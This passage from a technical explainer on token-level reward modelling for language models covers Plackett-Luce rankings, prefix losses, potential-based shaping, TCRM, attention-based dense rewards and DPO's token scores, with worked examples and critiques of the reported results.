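One way to get more information per prompt is to rank several responses. Yang and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For K responses in order of preference,

P(ranking) = Π_k [ exp(R_k) / (exp(R_k) + … + exp(R_K)) ]

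With two responses and summed token scores, the Plackett-Luce model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With three ranked responses whose rewards start equal, the push on each token's score is +2/3 in the best response, +1/6 in the middle one and −5/6 in the worst. Every token within a response still gets the same push, but each response is now compared with two others instead of one.

Ranking more summaries helped only slightly in their experiments, and most of the gain came from adding a third. They trained the averaged version of their reward model on rankings of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the mean of three ROUGE scores was 32.52 with two summaries, 32.63 with three and 32.64 with nine. On XSum, the corresponding means were 23.64, 23.71 and 23.73.

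Plackett-Luce makes assumptions only about whole responses. It assumes that adding a response leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. If two equally good responses each have a 50% chance of coming first and a near-copy of one is added, the model gives each of the three a one-in-three chance. A real judge would probably still put the distinctive response first about half the time. The assumption matters little for summaries that differ from one another, but more for many similar samples from one policy.

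### Labels on partial responses

A training loss can also apply the label before the response is complete, as outcome reward models do with labels of right and wrong. In the version that Lambert treats as canonical, every token of a correct solution gets the label 1, and each token's prediction has its own error. If the prediction at token t is p_t, its push is (1 − p_t)/T, so a token that already predicts the outcome stops moving while others continue. In a summed model, all the tokens share one error, so every score in the pair stops moving once the totals are right, even if the individual scores are odd.

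Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, do something similar with preferences. They want to steer a language model while it writes, so they need rewards for unfinished text. Their loss compares the first i tokens of the chosen response with the first i tokens of the rejected one:

loss_i = −log σ( R(first i chosen tokens) − R(first i rejected tokens) )

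The shorter response is padded to the length of the longer one. Training on partial responses of every length would take a lot of compute, so they are sampled at random, giving a training set 1.5 to 2 times the size of the original.

In their proofs, the reward of a partial response is the sum of its token rewards, so a token affects every prefix that includes it. If training covers every length, the total push on a token is the sum of 1 − p_i over all lengths i from its position to the end. For two four-token responses with every p_i at 0.5, the tokens in the chosen response get pushes of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The push therefore varies by position and is strongest on the opening, where the label usually carries the least information. If both responses open with the same tokens, the pushes on those tokens still cancel.

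Nobody compared these prefixes directly, and Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people would find it hard to do so. They interpret the label borrowed from the full responses as a forecast of which prefix leads to the winning response. They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive reward model, the difference between two prefix rewards gives the probability that the first prefix's full response beats the second's. So the label need not mean that "The capital" is better than "It is". If both openings lead to winning responses equally often, the labels average out and the rewards end up equal.

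This is a reasonable assumption for prefixes that contain much of the response. Nikulkov's results support it, since reward models with suitable training did far better than chance from the first halves alone. For prefixes of only a few tokens, the label is mostly noise, which a finite dataset may not average out. The forecast also depends on who wrote the rest of the response, so an opening that weak writers usually finished badly will get a low reward even if a better policy could finish it well.

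The proof also requires a single score per prefix to match every pairwise win rate, which is not always possible. Suppose responses that begin with opening A are worth 0 half the time and 10 half the time, those that begin with B are always worth 5, and those that begin with C are always worth 9. A and B beat each other equally often, so their rewards must be equal. But under Bradley-Terry, A's response beats C's 37% of the time and B's does so only 2% of the time, so their rewards must differ. Training a network of any size can therefore only produce a compromise between these win rates.

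Rashid and colleagues also ran a small human check on the standard alternative, a reward model trained only on full responses. Two people chose the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs, some of which were cut short. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on full summaries, and 50%, 43% and 50% on summaries cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. These figures are very rough, with only about ten pairs at each length, but they match Nikulkov's finding that standard reward models are close to chance on half-responses. The check did not include the model trained on prefixes, so it did not test whether that model agrees with people more often.

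### A preference at every step

*TokenRatio* goes down to single steps. It trains the language model itself, without a separate reward model, and assumes a Bradley-Terry preference between the two responses' tokens at each position t:

P(chosen token t preferred to rejected token t) = σ(S_chosen,t − S_rejected,t)

S is the score for writing a token after its own response's prefix. Depending on the version, it is either the total reward expected if the starting model writes the token and then finishes the response, or the advantage, which is how much that expectation exceeds the starting model's average at the same point. If each step uses the ordinary logistic loss, the loss pushes up the chosen token's score with strength (1 − p_t)/T, where p_t is that step's own probability and T is the length of the shorter response. Tokens beyond that length get no push.

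The positions need not correspond in meaning. If the responses are "It is Canberra." and "The capital is Sydney.", the steps compare "It" with "The", "is" with "capital", "Canberra" with "is", and a full stop with "Sydney". The third step makes no sense as a comparison of words, but it is more defensible as a comparison of how each response is likely to turn out, because "It is Canberra" has already named the right city and "The capital is" could still be followed by the wrong one. The method therefore relies on much the same assumption as Rashid and colleagues' loss, that the winning response was ahead at each step. *TokenRatio* denies that the method merely copies the label to every position, but the training loss does treat the chosen response's token as the winner at every step.

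*TokenRatio* does address one consequence of this. By the time the model reaches the full stop after "Canberra", the chosen response is already ahead, and the full stop should get no credit for that lead. The method therefore corrects for the difference between the two prefixes. One version estimates this difference with a small extra network, and the other uses the probabilities of the current and starting models. With Llama 3 8B, the average score on six general benchmarks was 68.4 without the correction, and 70.4 and 70.5 with the two versions of it. Direct preference optimization, a standard method that compares whole responses, scored 66.2, so removing the correction loses about half of the improvement over that method.

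Wrong labels may be harmful when each one affects every step. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs lowered both averages by 2.9 points. The competing methods in the paper were not retrained on the same noisy labels, so it is unclear whether the noise hurts step-level training more.

There is also a problem in how the paper gets from steps to whole responses. It defines the probability that one sequence is preferred to another as the product of the step probabilities. With two steps at 0.5 each, that gives 0.25 for the first response and 0.25 for the second. The missing half belongs to the cases in which the steps disagree. With 100 steps at 0.6 each, the product is below 10⁻²², although the chosen response is ahead at every step. The training loss averages over the steps instead of multiplying their probabilities, so these tiny numbers do not enter it directly.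 If one discards the cases of disagreement and rescales the rest to add up to 1, the probability becomes

σ( Σ_t (S_chosen,t − S_rejected,t) )

This is the Bradley-Terry model on summed scores, applied to the steps that the two responses share. We can therefore read a summed model as a set of separate contests, one per position, conditional on the same response winning all of them.

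## Do the individual token scores mean anything, or only their total?

Comparisons of complete responses determine the total of a response's token scores, up to a constant for each prompt. They don't determine the token scores themselves. Suppose a three-token response has a total of 1.2, and another response to the same prompt has a total of 0.2. The Bradley-Terry model gives the first response a 73% chance of winning, and any of these assignments produces that figure:

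| Assignment | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In C the second token looks like a mistake, while in A it looks neutral. More comparisons of complete responses can't settle which is right, because A, B and C all give the same probability for any given comparison.

The scores don't even have to rank two candidate words correctly. In the earlier example, the tokens of "It is Canberra." score 0.1, 0.0, 1.4 and 0.2, and "Sydney" scores −0.9 in the other response. If we move 2.4 points from "Canberra" to the full stop, the scores become 0.1, 0.0, −1.0 and 2.6. "Canberra" now scores lower than "Sydney", but the total is still 1.7, so the model still gives "It is Canberra." a 92% chance of winning.

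The network's shared weights make gradient descent more likely to reach some assignments of scores to tokens than others, so a trained model's token scores may be informative. But a good fit to the preference data is no evidence that they are.

### Equal totals and potential-based shaping

All the assignments with the same totals are related in a simple way. Let r and r′ be two sets of token scores that give every complete response the same total, and let d_t = r′_t − r_t be the difference at token t. For each partial response s_t, add up the differences so far:

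Φ(s_t) = d_0 + d_1 + … + d_(t−1)

At the prompt, Φ is zero. Each partial response has only one history (the only way to reach "It is" is to write "It" and then "is"), so Φ has a single value for each piece of text. The difference at one token is then the change in Φ:

r′_t = r_t + Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)

This is potential-based shaping, with Φ as the potential. At the end of a complete response, Φ is the difference between the two totals, which is zero. For the change from A to B in the table, Φ is 0.4 after the first token, 0.8 after the second and 0 after the third. For the change from A to C, it is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.

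The argument also works in reverse. If Φ is zero at the prompt and at every ending, it can take any value at each partial response, and the formula gives new token scores with the same totals. So the labels leave one number undetermined for every partial response. If the totals may also differ by a constant for each prompt, Φ equals that constant, instead of zero, at all the prompt's endings.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They studied reinforcement learning in general, where a designer might add hints to a sparse reward. For text, the result holds because shaping leaves the total score of every complete response unchanged. Two summed reward models can therefore give every token a different score and still have the same best policy.

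### Rewards or advantages

Let V(s) be the value of a partial response, the reward that a given policy can expect to collect from that point on. Because appending a token always leads to the same next state, a token's advantage over the policy's average choice is

A_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

which is the shaping formula with V as the potential. Adding up the advantages makes all the intermediate values cancel. V is zero at the end of the response, where there is nothing left to collect, so

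Σ A_t = Σ r_t − V(x)

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt x, so V(x) cancels too, and summed advantages predict the same preferences as summed rewards. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a lemma and uses it to derive a training method. The proof works for any policy, so a token score from a summed model could be a reward or an advantage under a good or bad policy, and we can't tell which from comparisons of complete responses.

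### Judging fragments by reward or by regret

The distinction does matter when people compare fragments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two accounts of how people judge a stretch of behaviour. On the standard account, people add up the reward collected during the stretch. On the alternative, they judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. If V* is the value under the best possible policy, the regret of a fragment that runs from s_0 to s_k without any element of chance is

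regret = V*(s_0) − [ Σ r_t + V*(s_k) ]

One example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second includes a penalty. Most people would prefer the second, and the regret model predicts this because it takes into account where each clip ends up.

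To see which account fits real judgements, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the collected-reward model and 0.69 for a coin flip. But the players had learned the game's rewards beforehand, which is easier than knowing the best way to continue a half-written essay.

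The reward and regret accounts agree on two complete responses to the same prompt, because both responses have the same starting value V*(x) and an ending value of zero. Knox and colleagues point out this special case. The accounts can disagree on text fragments. A half-finished proof with a sound plan may have received little reward so far, but its regret is zero if the plan is the best one.

Equal-length fragments, like the clips that Christiano and colleagues used, raise another problem for the collected-reward account. A constant added to every step's reward can't be inferred from the labels, yet it can determine whether the best policy finishes quickly or never finishes.

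If people judge by regret and developers fit a sum of rewards anyway, the learned scores approximate the advantages of the best policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that using the exact advantages as a reward keeps the same best policies, because it amounts to shaping with V* as the potential. It also makes learning easier, because the best action in every state scores zero and every worse action scores below zero, so an agent can pick the highest score at each step without planning ahead.

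Errors in the learned advantages may move the best action's score away from zero. In small grid worlds, this could make an agent go round in circles to collect reward, or stop too early. In 75 of 1,080 runs, treating the learned advantages as rewards gave a different result from picking the action with the highest advantage. The sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which approach did better in 73 of those 75 runs. Knox and colleagues also apply the regret account to chatbots, but they treat a whole reply as one action and take no position on treating tokens as separate actions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that the standard way of fine-tuning language models follows from either account.

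Labels on partial responses can also remove some of the freedom in Φ. The prefix loss of Rashid and colleagues constrains the running total at every length instead of only at the end. The running totals then have one best fit, up to a constant for each prompt and length, and so do the differences between candidate words at the same position. But the prefixes take their labels from the complete responses, so the scores are meaningful only to the extent that those labels also suit the prefixes.

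### A token's score as a change in expected reward

One choice of potential gives each token score a clear meaning. Let V_t now be the final reward that one would expect after reading the response up to and including token t, given how the policy usually continues. The token's score is the change in that expectation:

r_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

Suppose the policy always begins its answer with "It is", then writes "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, and ends with a full stop. If the final reward is 1.7 for "Canberra" and −0.7 for "Sydney", the expected reward after "It is" is 0.98. "Canberra" raises it to 1.7, so its score is +0.72. "Sydney" lowers it to −0.7, so its score is −1.68. "It", "is" and the full stops score zero because they don't change the expected reward. The scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ by 2.4, the same as the difference between the final rewards.

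These scores depend on the policy as well as on the words. If the policy wrote "Canberra" 99% of the time, the expected reward after "It is" would be 1.676, so "Canberra" would score only 0.024, although it is just as correct as before. A high score means that the response has turned out better than expected at that point. The scores can therefore mislead a reader who wants to know which words are good in themselves, because the scores for correct words are almost zero when the policy is reliably right.

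### Differences from an ordinary reward model

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets such differences from an ordinary last-token reward model without further training. It applies the model's output layer at every position and scores each token by the change in output from the previous position. If "Yes" settles a question about who created Mickey Mouse, the output should jump at "Yes", and that token should get most of the reward. The changes add up to the final score minus the output for the prompt alone, so the ranking of responses to the same prompt doesn't change.

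They trained policies with these token rewards and compared them with policies trained by ordinary PPO. The table gives the average score from the reward model, and how often GPT-4 judged the trained policy better or worse than the supervised model it started from. Nectar is a question-answering dataset, and TL;DR consists of Reddit posts to summarise.

| Dataset and base model | Reward: PPO | Reward: RED | GPT-4 wins and losses: PPO | GPT-4 wins and losses: RED |
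|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
| Nectar, LLaMA 3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 56.5%, 41.5% | 65.5%, 32.5% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA 3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 79.0%, 19.5% | 78.5%, 21.5% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 61.5%, 30.5% | 67.0%, 23.0% |

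The reward went up in all six cases, but the margin of wins over losses clearly improved in only three. In the other three, it barely changed or fell slightly. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each comes from about 200 comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little.

A third experiment, which used separate reward models for helpfulness and harm, also had mixed results. On LLaMA 3 with one version of PPO, RED raised the helpfulness score and increased the share of safe responses from 51.6% to 57.3%. On LLaMA with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, helpfulness rose but the share of safe responses fell from 44.2% to 37.0%.

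The gains in training don't show that the individual token scores were accurate. In a noise test in the same paper, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward except the last, then adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the usual spread of the rewards within a response, the policy still did better than one trained with a single reward at the end. They take this as a sign that the method is robust.

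Ordinary training does not make a reward model's intermediate outputs into forecasts, and in Nikulkov's half-response test such models picked correctly only 48% to 60% of the time. For the model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change in output from one token to the next was 9.18, so a typical change was about 3 points. Between two complete responses, a 3-point gap means the higher-scoring one has a 95% chance of winning, so the differences between intermediate outputs must be mostly noise. The models in the *RED* experiments may have had better intermediate outputs, but nothing in their training ensured it.

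### Training the intermediate scores to be forecasts

Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, calls his solution Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM). It keeps the last-token design and the Bradley-Terry loss, and adds two penalties on the intermediate outputs. If V_k is the output after token k and R is the output at the end, the penalties for one response are

lookahead = Σ (V_k − R)²

smoothness = Σ (V_(k−1) − V_k)²

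The lookahead penalty pulls every intermediate output towards the final one. The same opening can lead to good and bad endings, so the intermediate output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the final outputs that follow. If an opening leads to a reward of 2 half the time and 0 half the time, the best output for it is 1. In practice, an opening rarely occurs more than once or twice in the data, so the network has to average over similar openings.

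The smoothness penalty pulls each output towards the next one. If each output is the best forecast of the next, it is also the best forecast of the final one. Most tokens in a response are filler, and the penalty discourages changes in the score on them.

Training treats the later output in each penalty as a fixed target (a stop-gradient). Without this, the model could also reduce the penalty by moving the final score towards the earlier, less informed ones. The two penalties match the standard ways of training a value function in reinforcement learning. The first uses the final outcome as its target (Monte Carlo learning), and the second uses the next estimate (temporal-difference learning).

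TCRM improved the choices from half-responses but barely changed those from full responses. The comparison also includes an implicit reward model, which gets its token scores from the probabilities of a language model trained on the same preferences.

| Base model | Ordinary: full, half | Implicit: full, half | TCRM: full, half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9%, 48.0% | 78.2%, 73.6% | 84.2%, 63.5% |
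| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5%, 52.3% | 79.8%, 75.3% | 86.5%, 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3%, 50.4% | 83.3%, 78.0% | 89.7%, 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3%, 52.0% | 83.0%, 77.8% | 90.4%, 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2%, 60.1% | 83.4%, 79.7% | 93.6%, 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5%, 60.1% | 82.6%, 78.3% | 93.6%, 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6%, 51.1% | 84.4%, 79.8% | 92.5%, 84.7% |

The paper's summary describes a gain from 50% to as much as 88.9%, but the model that reached 88.9% has a baseline of 60.1%. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gain is only about five points. The implicit model scores 18 to 29 points higher than the ordinary one on half-responses but 6 to 11 points lower on full ones. It is a reasonable choice for scoring unfinished text with a small model, but a poor one for choosing between finished responses.

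Both penalties contribute to accuracy on half-responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lookahead penalty alone gave 77.9% at the weight used in the main experiments (0.01), and the smoothness penalty alone gave 61.1% at its weight (0.1). Too high a weight on either penalty lowers accuracy on full responses, which fell to 72.8% with a lookahead weight of 1. Nikulkov says that accuracy falls faster without the stop-gradient, but in his published figures the version without it scored higher at the same weight, at 83.8%.

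The result also depends on the data. On a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, TCRM chose correctly 72.5% of the time from full responses and 66.1% from halves. A TCRM model trained on the main dataset got only 62.6% and 58.0% on the same data. The two drops are similar in size, so the forecasts generalised about as well as the final scores.

The token scores look sensible in individual examples. One response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. When the question was the capital of Italy and the response was "It is Rome", the score fell during "It is" and recovered at "Rome".

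The outputs are still only approximate forecasts. If they were exact, the remaining error would be unrelated to the current score, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation: when the current score was high, the final score tended to be even higher. The forecasts are therefore too cautious. They also depend on the response continuing like the training data, and a policy gradually moves away from that data during training.

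### Finding the first wrong step

Half-response accuracy tests a running total at one point. ProcessBench is a harder test of individual scores, because the model must find the first wrong step in a solution to a maths problem, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Nikulkov marked a step as wrong when the change in score over that step was below a threshold, or used a similar rule. He selected the rule and threshold on one of the benchmark's four parts.

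| Model | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Individual steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Individual steps | 73.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, maths data | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Implicit model, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| RLHFlow, Llama 3.1 8B | Individual steps | 28.4 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, general data | Preferences between whole responses | 23.7 |

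TCRM has the best average among the models trained without step labels, though only by 1.7 points. The best step-labelled models score far higher, and size is not the main reason, since the one with 7 billion parameters scores 73.5. Some of the gap may come from their base models, which specialise in maths. Step labels don't guarantee a good result, since the RLHFlow model was trained on them and still did poorly. The general TCRM model scores about half as high as the one trained on maths. Training on preferences between whole responses, even with both penalties, was not enough to locate errors reliably.

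### Using the forecasts as a value function

PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward of an unfinished response. PPO compares the outcome with this prediction to decide how much to reinforce each token. TCRM's intermediate outputs are already such predictions, so the same network can serve as both reward model and value model. Nikulkov still gave the policy a single reward at the end of each response, so these experiments tested the predictions as a baseline and not as token rewards.

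With a frozen TCRM model in both roles, peak memory per GPU fell from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes (27%), and the time per training step fell from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). The policy also drifted 26% less from its starting point, and its responses got similar scores from a separate reward model. A second version, which adjusted the frozen model's predictions with a small trainable add-on, saved as much memory but no time. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the policy from this second version won 33.7% and the policy from ordinary PPO won 34.3%. Those comparisons did not include the first version, the only one that saved time.

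An ordinary value model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while TCRM was accurate from the start. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the ordinary value model caught up gave worse results, because the policy didn't improve during those steps.

### Dividing the reward by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take token rewards from another part of an ordinary reward model. When the model computes its final output, its attention mechanism puts a weight on each earlier token. They average these weights over the parallel units ("heads") of the last layer, rescale them to add up to 1 over the response, and give each token its share of the final reward:

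r_t = α_t R

The reward spread across tokens is often mixed with the usual reward at the end of the response, in proportions that keep the total at R. Scoring the response already produces the token weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

A large weight means the model drew on a token, but it is little evidence of whether the token helped or hurt. All the token rewards in a response have the same sign as R, even if one sentence is brilliant and another is terrible. The sign also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If "It is Canberra." has a reward of 1.7 and "Canberra" has 70% of the attention, "Canberra" gets 1.19, the highest token reward in the response. Subtracting 3 from the rewards of all responses to this prompt changes no preference, but the total becomes −1.3 and "Canberra" gets −0.91, the lowest token reward in the response. Differences between successive outputs don't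 have this problem, because the constant cancels.

The theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy requires a potential that depends only on the current state. Chan and colleagues argue that the theorem covers their method, with R times the attention on the tokens so far as the potential. But both R and the attention weights come from the finished response, so the same opening has different potentials depending on how the response ends.

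The token scores still sum to R, so the ranking of complete responses doesn't change. But PPO credits each token with the rewards from that token onwards, so partway through a response it can favor the worse ending. Suppose two endings follow the same opening. The better one gives a total reward of 2, with 80% of the attention on the opening, and the other gives a total reward of 1, with 20% on the opening. If the reward is distributed entirely by attention, the tokens of the better ending receive 0.4 and those of the worse ending receive 0.8. Mixing in enough of the usual final reward reduces this risk.

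Results conflict on whether attention weights are a good way to set token rewards. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue. Li and colleagues found that on Nectar the method did worse than PPO without any token rewards, with average rewards of −0.428 against 1.455 on LLaMA and 2.482 against 3.965 on LLaMA 3. On TL;DR, GPT-4 rated the two about equally. On ProcessBench, the attention weights of Nikulkov's own maths model averaged 24.7, while the changes in the same model's outputs averaged 44.9. Attention seems to be a poor guide to which step went wrong, at least in that model.

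*SCAR* (2025) makes a similar criticism, calling attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance. It proposes using Shapley values instead, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A segment's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the reward, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could be added. This is a principled way to split a total, but it differs from measuring the change in expected reward because it credits a segment for what it adds to the other segments, no matter how predictable the segment was.

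### Which uses need more than the total

| Use | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several finished responses | The total |
| Giving a policy one reward at the end | The total |
| Giving a policy a reward at every token, without discounting | The total, although the token scores affect how noisy the learning is |
| Predicting the reward of an unfinished response, for PPO or for dropping weak drafts | The running total at each point |
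| Choosing the next word by its score | The differences between candidate words at the same point |
| Weighting the tokens of a training text, or showing a user where a response went wrong | The individual token scores |

Individual token scores don't need to be meaningful to serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, because two sets of scores with the same total for every response give the policy the same average gradient. This no longer holds if the algorithm discounts later rewards or leaves some of them out of a token's credit, because the gradient then depends on where in the response the rewards arrive.

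For the last three uses, a developer has to add something to the preferences between whole responses, such as labels on parts of a response or penalties like TCRM's, and then test the scores on the task itself. A summed model that puts its whole reward on the last token can rank finished responses perfectly, but its running total is zero at every earlier point, so it doesn't help in choosing the next word.

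## Is a language model trained directly on preferences also a summed reward model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trained model still defines a reward for every response, and that reward is a sum of per-token scores.

DPO has the same goal as the third step of RLHF: maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model that training starts from. If the policy could be any distribution over responses, the best one would be

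π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The exponential makes high-reward responses more likely than they were under the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives the equation behind DPO, here in the form that *TGDPO* uses:

R(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

RLHF learns R first and then looks for the best policy. DPO puts the language model that it is training in place of π* and treats the right-hand side as the reward. Both responses in a pair have the same Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss:

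loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_chosen|x)/π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log[π(y_rejected|x)/π_ref(y_rejected|x)] )

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so each log-ratio is a sum:

β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ r_t, where r_t = β log[ π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ]

This step is exact. A token's score is positive if training made the token more likely in its context and negative if training made it less likely. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability doubled scores 0.069. The loss is the same as for any summed reward model, but the token scores come from the probabilities of two language models instead of a linear output layer.

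### The derivation from token rewards

The argument so far treats a whole response as one action, so the token scores might just be a by-product of the arithmetic. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss from rewards on single tokens. They assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model on the sum of unknown token rewards u_t, and that the policy maximises this sum under the KL penalty.

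1. Let V*(s) be the most that any policy can expect to collect from the partial response s onwards, after subtracting future KL penalties. At the end of a response, V* is zero.
2. The best policy changes each token's reference probability according to the token's reward and what can follow it:

   π*(a_t|s_t) = π_ref(a_t|s_t) · exp( [u_t + V*(s_(t+1)) − V*(s_t)] / β )

   Subtracting V*(s_t) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
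3. Taking logarithms gives the token score:

   β log[ π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] = u_t + V*(s_(t+1)) − V*(s_t)
4. Summed over the response, the intermediate values cancel and leave Σ u_t − V*(x).
5. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(x) cancels in the comparison, and the result is the DPO loss.

The third line is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. A DPO score is therefore the token's advantage under the policy that is optimal given the KL penalty.

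The earlier policy, used here as the reference model, writes "It is Canberra." 70% of the time, for a reward of 1.7, and "It is Sydney." 30% of the time, for a reward of −0.7. With β = 1, the value after "It is" is log(0.7e^1.7 + 0.3e^−0.7), or 1.38, so "Canberra" scores 0.32 and "Sydney" scores −2.08. These scores are lower than the 0.72 and −1.68 given by the change in ordinary expected reward, because V* is the value under the best policy, which writes "Canberra" 96% of the time.

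### Which rewards this form can represent

Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any token rewards up to shaping, meaning that for any u_t, some language model's log-ratios predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. The theorem takes the reference model and a positive β as given. Both responses must start from the same prompt and run to the end, so the theorem doesn't cover comparisons of fragments. It also assumes no discounting and no reward after a response ends. The reference model must give nonzero probability to every relevant response, because a ratio with zero in the denominator is undefined.

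The theorem is about what the form can represent. A weaker claim in the same paper is that every language model is the best policy for some set of token rewards, whether or not anyone trained it on preferences. The scores of a DPO model are therefore always advantages for some reward, but Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close that reward is to the true one.

Different sets of ordinary token scores can give the same totals, but in the log-ratio form, the totals of all complete responses determine every token score. The scores can be calculated by starting at the endings, where V* is zero, and working back to the prompt, because a text never returns to an earlier state. But this calculation needs the total for every response the reference model might write, and a preference dataset usually has only two responses per prompt. The network has to generalise to the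 rest, so in practice its token scores may be wrong even though its totals determine them uniquely.

### How the probabilities limit the scores

A linear output layer can give any token any score. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1 at every step, which ties the scores of all the candidate tokens together:

Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) = Σ_a π(a|s) = 1

In other words, the average of exp(r_t/β) under the reference model is always 1. Here is an example with two possible tokens and β = 0.1.

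| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.047 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.092 |

The average score is −0.022 when the token is sampled from the reference model and +0.019 when it is sampled from the trained model. The first average is −β times KL(reference ‖ trained), and the second is +β times KL(trained ‖ reference). KL divergence is never negative, so the averages have these signs whenever the two models differ. A DPO model therefore tends to give a positive total to its own text and a negative total to the reference model's.

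Because the probabilities at each step must add up to 1, the scores can't all shift by the same amount, as they can when a linear layer adds its constant b to every token's score. With β = 0.1, raising all the scores at one step by 0.1 would make the probabilities add up to about 2.7.

Each score r_t is also at most β log(1/π_ref), because the trained model's probability can't exceed 1. At β = 0.1, a token that the reference model gives a 99% probability can score at most about 0.001, while a token with a 1% probability can score up to about 0.46. Scores have no lower limit, so a predictable token can reduce the total reward a lot but increase it only slightly.

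For this reason, a DPO model can hardly put all the reward for a good response on the last token. Once a response is clearly finished, the end-of-response token is almost certain under the reference model, so its score can't be far above zero. The reward has to go to earlier tokens, where the reference model might have written something else.

Training has the same tilt. A label still pushes equally on every token score in a response, by 1 − p. But the network changes its probabilities through logits, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities, and the push on the written token's logit is

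β(1 − p)(1 − π(a_t|s_t))

Training pushes a token with a 50% probability 50 times as hard as a token with a 99% probability. An ordinary summed reward model has no such mechanism for giving filler tokens smaller updates.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability drops by 10, and the rejected response's drops by 40. The rewards are then −1 and −4, and the model assigns 95% probability to the recorded choice. But the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than before. Over 200 tokens, a 5% fall in each token's probability is enough to cause this.

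Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected. The average token score on the reference model's text starts at zero and must become negative once the trained model differs from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference, so the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own text and their average score should fall too. The argument is exact only if the reference model has fully learned the distribution of chosen responses, but it agrees with the experiment, which used Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, and the Reddit summaries. With this initial fine-tuning, the rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses declined while the gap between them grew. Without it, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

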